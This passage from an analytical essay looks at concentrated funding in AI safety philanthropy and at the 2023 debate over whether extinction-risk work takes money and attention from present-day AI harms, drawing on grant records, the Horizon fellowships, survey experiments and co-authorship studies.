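The last column may matter more than the reserves. If an organisation loses 40 percent of its funding, the remaining donors can fill the gap by giving two-thirds more. If it loses 70 percent, they would have to more than triple their gifts, which is rarely realistic, so the organisation needs a new large donor, and finding one takes time. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, says he once waited six months before Open Philanthropy told him it would not fund some of his projects. After six months, the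 organisation that lost 70 percent would have less than three months of reserves left, and the one that lost 40 percent would have nine.

These figures assume that the other donors keep giving. In 2022, a bankruptcy and falling share prices hit two of the largest donors at the same time. If the remaining donors also cut their gifts by 20 percent, reserves last 11.5 months for a grantee that got 40 percent of its funding from the lost donor, and 7.9 months for one that got 70 percent. Having several donors still helps, but it adds less than four months instead of more than six.

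### Limits on one donor's share

Some grantees now limit how much they will take from any one source. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that many of its top grantees wanted only a minority of their funding to come from a single donor such as Good Ventures. Under such a limit, each dollar from another donor can let a grantee accept about one more from Good Ventures.

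An organisation that takes no more than half its income from Good Ventures can accept up to $400,000 from it if other donors give $400,000. If a new donor gives $100,000 more, that maximum rises to $500,000. With a 40 percent limit, each dollar from other donors would let the organisation accept about 67 cents from Good Ventures, because the ratio is 0.4 to 0.6. Open Philanthropy has also occasionally offered formal one-for-one matches.

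Each dollar from an outside donor brings in a matching dollar from Good Ventures only if the grantee has reached its limit and Good Ventures wants to give more. Even then, Good Ventures might otherwise have given the matching dollar to another AI safety group, in which case the field gains only the donor's own dollar. Limits can also hurt the grantee. Under a 50 percent limit, an organisation that can raise only $300,000 a year elsewhere cannot have a budget above $600,000, even if Good Ventures would give it $1 million.

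Open Philanthropy published its appeal on 2 October 2025. Staff offered to advise anyone giving at least $250,000 a year and claimed they could typically find these donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. The post does not show how they calculated this, and Open Philanthropy had an interest in attracting donors. But they are right that a conservative policy group may be more persuasive if it has conservative donors, and that a group working on European policy may need European ones. A donor can also do unusually well by funding good projects that Good Ventures has declined.

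New donors who all follow Open Philanthropy's advice make grantees less vulnerable to one donor leaving, but they don't add independent judgment, because the same staff can still overlook the same project. Open Philanthropy acknowledged its blind spots and pointed donors to other advisers, Longview Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Habryka thought a new large donor should set up a separate organisation. Moskovitz hoped Good Ventures could become one of several important donors to Open Philanthropy, and said he would be willing to leave its board.

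### What one large funder can do well, and badly

A committed donor with expert staff can build a field much faster than a collection of cautious ones. Open Philanthropy says its grants helped Epoch AI become a widely cited source of data on AI progress. It also funded BlueDot Impact, whose courses have trained more than 4,500 people, and MATS, which reports that 80 percent of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. These accounts come from the funder and its grantees, and some of the people they trained would have entered the field anyway. Still, new organisations with few other donors could hardly have grown so quickly without a patient backer.

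Concentrated funding can also prevent bad grants, because a reckless project needs only one donor's approval and has fewer donors to ask. Another participant argued that FTX's money had flowed rapidly into projects that damaged effective altruism's reputation, and that more funders would make such spending harder to stop.

Relying on a single donor is also dangerous for unusual but valuable research. Berger's staff at Open Philanthropy wanted to explore whether digital minds could deserve moral concern, but Good Ventures refused to fund the work, so they had to look for another donor. Open Philanthropy admits that it was slow to recognise the growing value of technical safety research, and was glad that a smaller fund had already begun paying for it.

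The dispute over conservative groups is harder to settle. Habryka said that Open Philanthropy avoided anything even slightly right of centre in American policy. Muehlhauser called this exaggerated, saying that Good Ventures had ruled out only some kinds of advocacy, that other donors had millions available for the rest, and that strong proposals were scarcer than money. His critics answered that people don't develop proposals they expect the main donor to reject. If they are right, the donor's preferences partly caused the shortage of strong proposals, so the shortage can't show that those preferences did no harm.

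Dependence may also have discouraged people from looking for alternatives. Habryka had worked on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and on Lightspeed Grants, a programme to help new donors give money away, and he says Open Philanthropy staff repeatedly discouraged both. Moskovitz apologised for any such discouragement and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the time lost. He also accepted Habryka's report that his own decisions had a chilling effect, which he had not intended.

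Muehlhauser answered a related worry by posting examples of Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees criticising leading AI companies. These are evidence that its funding does not stop people from criticising those companies, but criticising one's own donor is riskier. One participant in *lukeprog's quick takes* guessed that public criticism of Moskovitz could cost a grantee its funding. Habryka criticised him at length, but only after Lightcone had lost its support. Grantees who still depend on Good Ventures have more reason to keep quiet, so a public discussion cannot show how many of them fear losing their funding.

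## 2023: The charge that long-term risk takes money from present harms

In 2023 the old complaint that fear of future AI distracts from present harm spread from blogs and academic papers to national newspapers and the US Congress. Critics were by then making four separate claims: that talk of extinction diverts money and legislators' attention, that a small circle of donors makes research uniform, that the philosophy behind the research undervalues people harmed now, and that AI companies benefit. Funding records could settle only whether money was diverted.

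### How the quarrel became public

Within months of ChatGPT's release, politicians and the public were arguing about AI. More than 30,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023, which called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. Bristow and colleagues recount that other researchers objected that the institute had put speculative risks ahead of harm the industry was already causing. Timnit Gebru was one of these critics, though she had set out to start a "Slow AI" movement the year before.

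Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known AI researchers, then left Google, saying he was increasingly worried about the risks. According to Campos and Schiff, his departure added to the resentment because he had not reacted the same way when Google pushed Gebru out.

In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, count more than 100 AI professors among the signatories. The heads of nearly all the leading AI companies also signed. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published on 31 May, argued in response that other AI risks were just as important and much more urgent, because people misusing AI could do the same damage as a rogue system, and sooner. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, writing in Scientific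 American, listed the dangers they considered real, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and management software that cheats workers of their wages.

Both organisations had received money from technology fortunes, though mostly from different ones. The Future of Life Institute had received large gifts from Elon Musk in 2015 and Vitalik Buterin in 2021. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million in late 2022, a few months before the extinction statement.

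### Does talk of extinction divert money and attention?

Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League made the best-known version of this claim. In an essay that AIPressRoom reposted as *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, she objected to people who minimise existing harms by calling hypothetical ones more important. She wrote that this "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". She did not oppose preventing deadly AI, and suggested that governments ban autonomous weapons and that companies afraid of extinction stop releasing the tools they fear. A donor could therefore fund research on catastrophic risks without minimising existing harms in the way she objected to.

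To show that money moved, a critic would need to find a funder who cut or refused grants for work on present-day harms because they were worried about extinction. The usual reply, which Krakovna and Alexander made before 2023, is that the two kinds of work mostly have different donors. Buolamwini's own organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, names Ford, MacArthur and individual donors as its supporters.

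That reply does not cover people who first thought of giving to AI causes in 2023. Suppose a newly rich engineer reads about the extinction statement and gives $1 million to a safety laboratory. If the year's headlines had been about wrongful arrests instead, she would have given the money to Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League. The League has missed out on $1 million, but the loss would not appear in any existing donor's accounts.

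A large total for advanced AI safety is not evidence that money was diverted from work on present harms either. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the European research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp complain that schools of thought concerned with the far future receive "outsized resources". One of their examples is Open Philanthropy's $336 million, which they describe as money for alignment research, although nearly a third of it went to CSET. Even if the whole sum had paid for alignment, it would not show that anyone else received less.

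The claim about attention is harder to dismiss, because legislators have limited time. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said many people feel they get "one shot" at a technology issue before Congress stops paying attention. Jeffrey Hiday, a spokesman for the think tank RAND, replied that analysts can discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. That is probably true of analysts, because think tanks can hire more of them, but Venkatasubramanian's concern was the limited attention of Congress.

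Testing his claim would require comparing hearings, bills and staff time with what Congress would have done without the warnings about extinction. Advocates for people harmed now did get some attention in 2023. Buolamwini joined President Biden for a closed-door roundtable in June, according to Time's *Joy Buolamwini*. In September her organisation, the ACLU, Public Citizen and Data for Black Lives held a briefing on Capitol Hill, which Senator Cory Booker attended. The advocates were therefore not shut out, but these meetings don't show how much more attention they might have received without the warnings. Later attempts to measure attention address that question more directly.

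### The Horizon fellowships

In autumn 2023, Politico's investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* provided the most detailed evidence about influence on legislators. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" in 2022. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million that year for the first group of fellows. American law lets non-profits pay people to work in government in this way.

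Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three main allies of Senate leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow. Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for companies that develop advanced AI, had one too. Most of the offices answered Politico's questions about what the fellows did:

| Office | Fellow's subject | What the office told Politico |
|---|---|---|
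| Senator Heinrich | AI | Senior staff supervise the fellow, and the senator decides policy |
| Senator Rounds | AI | No reply |
| Senator Young | Biosecurity | The fellow has little to do with AI policy |
| Senator Blumenthal | AI (previously worked at OpenAI) | The senator decides for himself; no answer on whether the fellow worked on licensing |
| House Science Committee | AI | Policy staff direct the fellow's work |
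| Senate Commerce Committee | AI | The fellow worked mostly on the CHIPS Act, and the committee later hired him or her |

Other current and former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and at RAND and CSET.

Critics accused the fellows of steering Congress away from present harms. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Critics also saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, which new laws would affect. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has particular policy interests. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, called for full disclosure of where the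 fellows came from.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, choose fellows for their belief in long-term risks or direct them to particular offices. He said Horizon was now independent of Open Philanthropy, but did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from that funder. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, said it had played no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows. He also said it funded many AI policy groups that did not particularly share its concern about catastrophe, and rejected the idea that money motivated the funders or their grantees.

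In a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also promised to value ideological diversity and did not require any particular worldview. The denials about screening may therefore be true, but the programme may still have attracted people worried about catastrophe.

Politico showed that the fellows had access, but it did not identify a bill or hearing on present-day harms that Congress dropped because of the fellows. A better test would compare how priorities changed in offices with and without fellows, ideally including offices that asked for a fellow but did not get one. The first grant was less than 1 percent of Open Philanthropy's $336 million for AI safety, so even if the fellows changed what Congress discussed, a table of grants would hardly show it.

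Open Philanthropy also funded think tanks that advised Congress. It gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on advanced AI. The same month, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to people at the Omidyar Network, saying he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. He described it as his own work rather than a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he made that request because the proposal was unfinished, and that the grants did not affect its recommendations. In September Alstott testified to a Senate panel, and Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had underscored his fright. Romney's remark is decent evidence that the warnings reached a senator, but not that he cared less about discrimination afterwards.

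Disclosure seems reasonable whatever one thinks of catastrophic risk, since voters should know who pays the people helping to write laws. Stretton's stricter rule would have serious drawbacks. Zwetsloot and Levine pointed out that other groups, such as TechCongress, also pay for technology fellows, and Congress has few experts of its own. Zwetsloot hoped that permanent staff would one day make programmes like his unnecessary.

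### Do a few donors make research uniform?

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, criticised the AI safety field in the journal *Science* in July 2023. According to Campos and Schiff, Lazar and Nelson called the field a "near-monoculture" and observed that the people who build potentially harmful AI have close social ties to those trying to prevent the harm.

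Large donors cannot have created this uniformity alone. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had developed many of the field's central ideas before Open Philanthropy became its main funder in 2016, and Campos and Schiff attribute the monoculture partly to the rationalist community that grew up around MIRI. But donors can entrench a culture by funding the ways its ideas spread. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes four of these: online communities (including career advice), forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. A wealthy donor can easily pay for more of all four. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that researchers who built their own intellectual world outside universities may have lost some of academia's strengths as well as its drawbacks.

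People in advanced AI safety also disagree bitterly among themselves. Some want to halt the development of advanced AI, while others want to improve language models until they can do safety research. Some regard Anthropic and OpenAI as the most responsible companies, while others blame them for speeding up the race. People in the field agree more on starting assumptions, such as that AI could plausibly lead to catastrophe, than on what to do.

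One could test whether donors narrowed safety research by checking whether grantees changed subject after receiving money, and by comparing the proposals donors accepted with those they rejected. But even a clear result would be little evidence of whether safety research took money from AI ethics, because it could draw donors away from ethics or leave that field well funded, however varied the safety research was.

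### Does the philosophy undervalue people harmed now?

Gebru and Torres object to the values behind the work. They argue that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across most tasks, is rooted in Anglo-American eugenics. In their view, the AGI movement retains discriminatory attitudes, builds systems that harm marginalised groups, and uses the language of safety to avoid accountability. They call the related beliefs "TESCREAL", an acronym that covers transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and four other schools of thought. Longtermism is roughly the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions.

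Gebru and Torres mainly criticize the effort to build AGI, which many people in advanced AI safety also fear. They recommend building systems for defined tasks, for which engineers can write safety procedures, and someone worried about extinction could agree. Defenders answer that the acronym TESCREAL groups distinct ideas together, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its supporters believe. Bristow and colleagues add that even critics of these ideologies are unsure how many AI developers hold them. The history that Gebru and Torres describe might be a reason to distrust the people who set a donor's priorities, but it cannot show whether the danger is real.

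Müller and Spielkamp instead attack the use of expected values, especially when longtermists count future generations. Suppose one project would certainly save 10,000 lives, and another, at the same cost, would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, the second project saves 8,000 lives in expectation, fewer than the first. But if a trillion people might live in the future, it saves about a million in expectation, 100 times as many as the first.

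Müller and Spielkamp reply that such probabilities are experts' personal judgments about something that has never happened, unlike the observed frequency of heads in coin tosses. They also hold that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. They suspect longtermists of neglecting disasters with complicated causes. For example, human rights abuses could weaken democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against an existential threat.

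The usual defence is that a larger risk deserves more money, even without counting future generations. If the second project lowered the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, it would save an expected 80,000 people alive today, eight times as many as the first. Ignoring every probability that rests on judgment would also rule out preparing for any unprecedented disaster. But if the estimated reduction in risk were ten times too high, the first project would be expected to save more of the people now alive.

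Research might narrow the disagreement about probabilities, but funding figures cannot settle how much to count people who do not yet exist or whether rights can be traded against expected lives. These are questions about values, so donors who agree on what funding the field has received could still disagree about where to give next.

### Do AI companies benefit?

Raji and Venkatasubramanian feared that licensing would protect the leading companies from competition, because few others could meet the requirements. Müller and Spielkamp think a focus on the far future suits companies even without new rules. They reason that companies would lose their profits only if AI became uncontrollable, and then nobody would be left to care, whereas rules on discrimination or copyright could cost companies money now. Bristow and colleagues note that talk of extinction also makes a company's technology sound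 powerful, which helps the company attract staff and investors.

Levine argued the opposite, that licensing rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic but leave smaller firms free because their systems are less dangerous. Whether he is right depends on how legislators write the rules. A $5 million licence is trivial for a company with $10 billion but takes half the budget of a start-up with $10 million. However, the start-up pays nothing if the law covers only systems too expensive for it to build.

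The companies also disagreed with each other about licensing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress to license advanced AI, while Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing in a June 2023 tweet because it "looks like picking winners". So at least one leading figure rejected a safety law that critics expected to help his company. But a single tweet is weak evidence, and his reason was close to the critics' own.

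People in both fields also support measures that companies would not welcome now, such as independent audits and legal liability for harm. Bristow and colleagues report that both groups believe technology companies usually fail to take responsibility for AI seriously. Yet Campos and Schiff find that advanced AI safety groups have formed closer alliances with AI companies than with AI ethics researchers, who seem more natural partners. They warn that these ties may make it harder for safety organisations to fund projects hostile to the industry. Critics on the political right later voiced similar suspicions about the same donors.

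Evidence that a company benefited from warnings about extinction risk does not show that the warnings were false or insincere, or that groups working on present-day harms lost money. Showing that companies used extinction risk to avoid other regulation would require records of lobbying and of the laws that followed.

### The complaint in the other direction

Some people who fear catastrophe think present-day harms get too much attention. Bristow and colleagues report that these people worry that dealing only with today's algorithms may be like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Others object to calling both kinds of work "AI safety". Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* quotes Mike Solana of the venture capital firm Founders Fund, who thought it absurd to use one term for saving civilisation and for making AI-generated pictures more diverse.

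The definition of AI safety can affect budgets. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes a "simple and appealing" account on which any project that aims to reduce harm from AI counts as safety research. Suppose a government has $10 million for AI safety, all of which would have gone to research on catastrophic risks. If officials adopt the broader definition and spend $4 million on audits for bias, research on catastrophic risks loses $4 million. But the broader programme might win more votes and a larger budget.

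This complaint needs the same evidence as Buolamwini's. For private money in 2023, it is no better supported, because Open Philanthropy's AI programme was meant for catastrophic risks, regardless of what other groups called their work. Some work on present harms may also reduce the risk of catastrophe. An essay in Noema argued that researchers would have several chances to prevent an AI catastrophe by solving tangible problems, and that this did not require making extinction risk a global priority.

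### Attempts to drop the two-camp picture

Bristow and colleagues think the quarrel persists partly because people treat two stereotypes as real groups. They point out that people on both the political left and right take uncontrollable AI seriously, and that groups such as open-source developers, security professionals and people outside rich countries fit neither camp. Researchers who keep hearing that they must choose a side may start to behave as the stereotypes predict.

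They suggest that institutions assign different harms to different departments. A foundation that did this could protect its budget for work on discrimination from a sudden alarm about extinction, but its board would still have to decide how large each budget should be. They also want researchers to test disputed claims, including the claim that the two fields compete for resources, and to say publicly when the other side is right. In *We are fighting a shared battle*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum proposes a broad political coalition, arguing that existential and other harms require largely the same actions.

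In November 2023 Lazar helped organise a two-day meeting at Stanford that brought AI safety researchers together with specialists in fairness and accountability. According to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), the meeting aimed to reduce both present and future harms by studying AI together with the society that uses it. A grant for such work would be hard to classify as near-term or long-term.

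Some critics reject cooperation between the two camps. Others in AI ethics first want safety researchers to admit that talking about extinction helps technology companies, whether or not the risk is real. Bristow and colleagues believe that outright opponents are a minority, but they give no count.

Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch take long-term risks seriously and say that the two kinds of work could in theory inform each other. But they consider the two perspectives "structurally at odds" as long as longtermists give overwhelming weight to preventing unlikely extinctions, because present harms will then always rank lower. That is a fair objection to a funder who ranks all grants on one scale that includes trillions of future people. It applies less to a foundation that sets aside a fixed share of its budget for each kind of harm.

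## 2023 to 2026: Evidence on whether one agenda displaced the other

Few of the people who argued in 2023 about whether advanced AI safety distracts from present-day harms offered any data. Since then, researchers have measured public opinion, web searches and co-authorship, and foundations have published records of several more years of grants. Most of this evidence concerns attention, so it bears only indirectly on the displacement rate, which is the number of dollars that work on present-day harms loses because of each extra dollar given to advanced AI safety.

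In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) assess the distraction claim by asking whether talk of extinction caused each effect that critics blame on it, and whether that effect then took anything away from work on current harms. Critics say, for example, that the talk fed hype and investment in AI. Swoboda and colleagues think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and that faster development then made more people worry about extinction. The same questions apply to any fall in funding for AI ethics after 2023.

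### What people worry about after reading about extinction

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim on members of the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States, for three online experiments between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read five about its immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

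Participants then rated whether AI could cause each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table compares people who read about existential risk with the control group. The P-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P-values because they tested many hypotheses at once.

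| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Corrected P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| AI could cause existential harm | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI could cause immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI could cause immediate harm | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
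| Likelihood of immediate harm | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm, and mostly did not make them less worried about immediate harm. The exception was the 0.42-point fall in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third experiment did not reproduce this fall. Its published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, which is consistent with a fall of about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale but not one of 0.42. Participants in the third experiment also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

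By 2024 the control group had already been exposed to a year of news stories about extinction from AI, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines, not the effect of the whole public debate. Hoes was more cautious than the article's title, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks did not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

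Participants could also rate both kinds of harm highly, whereas a foundation officer who awards money to one cause has less left for the other. Public concern may influence small donors, and perhaps foundations in the long run, but the opinions of a dozen trustees matter far more to a group like the Algorithmic Justice League than those of 10,800 survey participants. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review article, similarly treats the result as evidence against distraction among individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the agendas of institutions.

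### Policies, web searches and followers

In December 2023, a writer who works in AI governance checked the claim that one agenda had displaced the other against five indicators: new policies, Google searches, followers on Twitter (now X), grants, and the history of environmentalism. The writer disclosed being closer to the people who worry about extinction and considered each indicator weak on its own.

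The policies were mostly reassuring for people concerned with present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI of late October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and Joy Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights, privacy and election interference. The British government's AI safety summit that November gave present harms less attention. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, while the fourth covered democracy, human rights, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to problems such as bias. That may be true, but leaving these problems to other processes can also reduce the time ministers spend on them.

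The writer used search data to estimate how interest in 14 topics, advocates and organisations changed with interest in existential risk from AI, after allowing for interest in AI generally. In ten cases the effect was indistinguishable from zero. In the other four, an increase of one standard deviation (a measure of usual variation) in searches for existential risk was associated with increases of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and 0.4 for the linguist Emily Bender, and with decreases of 0.3 for copyright and 0.1 for "AI ethics".

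The effects are small and depend on the assumption that nothing else affected both kinds of search. Bender publicly attacked the extinction warnings, so a single news story about the dispute could have led readers to search for both. Copyright is also a much broader subject than AI. The writer accepted that the model was inaccurate and offered it only as weak evidence.

Well-known critics of AI companies gained Twitter followers faster during and after the extinction warnings, with sudden jumps for Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan. The dispute probably brought them some of these followers, but that doesn't show that it brought them funding. The comparison with environmentalism is even weaker evidence, because nobody knows whether governments would have done more about air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, if they had worried less about climate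 change.

### Could researchers move from one field to the other?

Grants may also follow researchers whom safety organisations hire away from AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller found that 83 percent of co-authorship links connected researchers in the same field. They did not study jobs or funding, but their data give some idea of how many people could move from ethics to safety.

A study of 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 used 216 keywords and then a language model to pick out the 6,442 on safety or ethics. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, 27 percent had used only safety keywords, 22 percent only ethics keywords, and 51 percent both. Some of this overlap comes from the keyword lists, since "AI transparency" counted as a safety term and "transparency" as an ethics term. Still, many researchers clearly know something of both fields. Nearly a third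 of the links involving an ethics researcher were with someone outside ethics.

Roytburg and Miller also measured how often a chain of five or fewer co-authorships connected two researchers. Such a chain connected 16.9 percent of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 percent if the labels had been random. They present this as evidence of a divide. The figure was 23.6 percent for pairs of safety researchers but only 15 percent for pairs of ethics researchers. Ethics researchers were slightly less connected to each other than to safety researchers, which suggests that their field is scattered as well as separate.

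The separation probably reduces competition for grants, because researchers with different conferences, departments and reviewers tend to apply to different programmes. The paper's "safety" category is much wider than advanced AI safety, since it includes work on stopping today's chatbots from producing harmful content. A researcher in that area might compete with an ethics group for a government grant without having worked on catastrophic risk. Job histories would be better evidence. Researchers could follow the 1,003 authors who had used only ethics keywords, count how many took posts at safety organisations, and check whether their former employers then lost grants.

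### Grants to groups working on present-day harms

The most direct of the five indicators was a list of 11 grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations to three groups: the Algorithmic Justice League, Timnit Gebru's institute DAIR, and AI for the People, which informs Black communities about the harms of technology. The four grants from 2023 totaled $3.28 million, almost as much as the $3.48 million awarded from 2019 to 2021. The writer warned that foundations take months to decide on grants, so MacArthur might have chosen its 2023 grantees before the extinction warnings. The list was therefore evidence against a sudden collapse in funding, but not against a slower decline.

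It also left out some funding. InfluenceWatch's *Code for Science and Society*, a profile on a partisan website, reports that MacArthur gave a further $1.25 million for DAIR in 2023. The Heising-Simons Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $400,000 that year.

Foundations have since had time to change their minds. Ford approved another grant to DAIR in April 2025, according to Ford Foundation's *General Support*, and one to Buolamwini's group that October, according to Ford Foundation's *Core support for the Algorithmic Justice League*. Because the grants cover periods of different lengths, the last column of the table divides each by its length:

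| Recipient | Foundation | Awarded | Amount | Period | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIR | Ford | 2021 | $1 million | 3 years | $333,000 |
| DAIR | Ford Foundation | August 2023 | $1.1 million | 2 years | $550,000 |
| DAIR | Ford Foundation | April 2025 | $1.25 million | 21 months | $714,000 |
| DAIR | MacArthur | 2021 | $1 million | 2 years | $500,000 |
| DAIR | MacArthur Foundation | 2025 | $800,000 | 22 months | $436,000 |
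| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford Foundation | May 2021 | $570,000 | 5 years | $114,000 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford Foundation | August 2023 | $1.33 million | 3 years | $443,000 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford Foundation | October 2025 | $710,144 | 2 years | $355,000 |
| Center on Race and Digital Justice | Ford Foundation | November 2023 | $600,000 | 2 years | $300,000 |
| Center on Race and Digital Justice | Ford Foundation | October 2025 | $400,000 | 2 years | $200,000 |

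Ford's support for DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League rose sharply in 2023. In 2025, DAIR got more per year from Ford but less from MacArthur than in 2021, and Ford's new grants to the other two groups were smaller per year than their previous ones. AI for the People received three grants totaling $570,000 between 2020 and 2023, according to MacArthur Foundation's *AI for the People*, which listed no later award as of November 2025. Ford had given the AI Now Institute $125,000 a year from 2019, and in November 2025 it approved just over $1 million for a single year, according to Ford Foundation's *General support for AI Now’s research*.

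Some of the 2025 money may not have been new. Small projects often receive grants through a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that handles money on their behalf. Ford's 2023 grant for DAIR went to a sponsor and ran until September 2025, but its next grant, for $1.25 million, went directly to DAIR and started in January 2025. If Ford moved the unspent part of the old grant into the new one, about $412,500 of the new grant was not additional funding. Even so, Ford's support for DAIR would average about $646,000 a year from October 2023 to September 2026, nearly twice the 2021 rate. The Algorithmic Justice League also changed sponsors in 2025 while an older grant was still running, so its latest award may overlap in the same way.

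An organisation's accounts can reveal problems that a list of grants misses. Data & Society's *Financial Statements* (2026) show contributions of $5.78 million in the year to May 2024 and $6.46 million in the following year, a rise of 12 percent. But these figures include promises of later payment. After subtracting the growth in unpaid promises, cash donations fell 24 percent, from about $5.4 million to $4.1 million. Much of this fall is due to timing, since donors were due to pay $3.7 million of the promised money within a year.

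Other figures in the accounts are harder to explain by timing. Three donors supplied 46 percent of Data & Society's revenue in the first year and 64 percent in the second, so revenue from everyone else fell from about $3.2 million to $2.4 million. The institute spent 44 percent more on fundraising. Its reserves without donor restrictions fell from $7.5 million in May 2023 to $3.6 million two years later, although total reserves hardly changed. Donations from smaller donors may have become harder to find, or one or two large grants may have happened to arrive in the same year. The accounts contain neither the donors' names nor any evidence that advanced AI safety was responsible.

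Foundations have also promised new money. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People*, the foundation committed $10 million to work aligned with Humanity AI, a coalition of funders that plans to spend more than $500 million over five years. The coalition's subjects include the arts and education, so only part of the $500 million will pay for work on present-day harms. On this evidence, a general collapse in funding for such work after 2023 looks very unlikely. A smaller loss is still possible, because ChatGPT might have brought the groups doing this work even more money if there had been no extinction warnings.

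### How far research on charities carries over

Economists have measured displacement much more carefully for ordinary charities than for AI funding, but Andreoni and Payne's estimates partly reflect charities that cut their own fundraising after receiving a government grant. A group working on discrimination has no reason to cut its fundraising when somebody else funds a safety laboratory, and Data & Society increased its fundraising.

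A household that loses interest in a cause can keep its money, but American foundations must pay out a minimum amount each year, so trustees who lose interest in one programme will usually spend more on another. Crowding out among foundations should therefore appear as a shift between programmes. It will also be much more erratic than among households, because the choices of thousands of households average out, while one new president can change the total for five or six foundations.

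Other research suggests how one gift might attract more. In field experiments on fundraising, charities have told some potential donors, chosen at random, that somebody had already made a large gift. Those people have given more than the others, perhaps because they took the gift as a sign that a well-informed donor trusted the charity. The Markup, a news organisation, similarly used an early grant to help raise much more.

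In both cases, though, the later money went to the same organisation as the first gift. Ford cannot learn from a large donation to a safety laboratory whether DAIR is well run. A cautious board might conclude from such a donation that AI is a respectable subject for philanthropy, which could help both agendas. The donation would probably have little effect on foundations that employ their own technology specialists and were already funding AI ethics by 2019.

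### A test using foundations' tax filings

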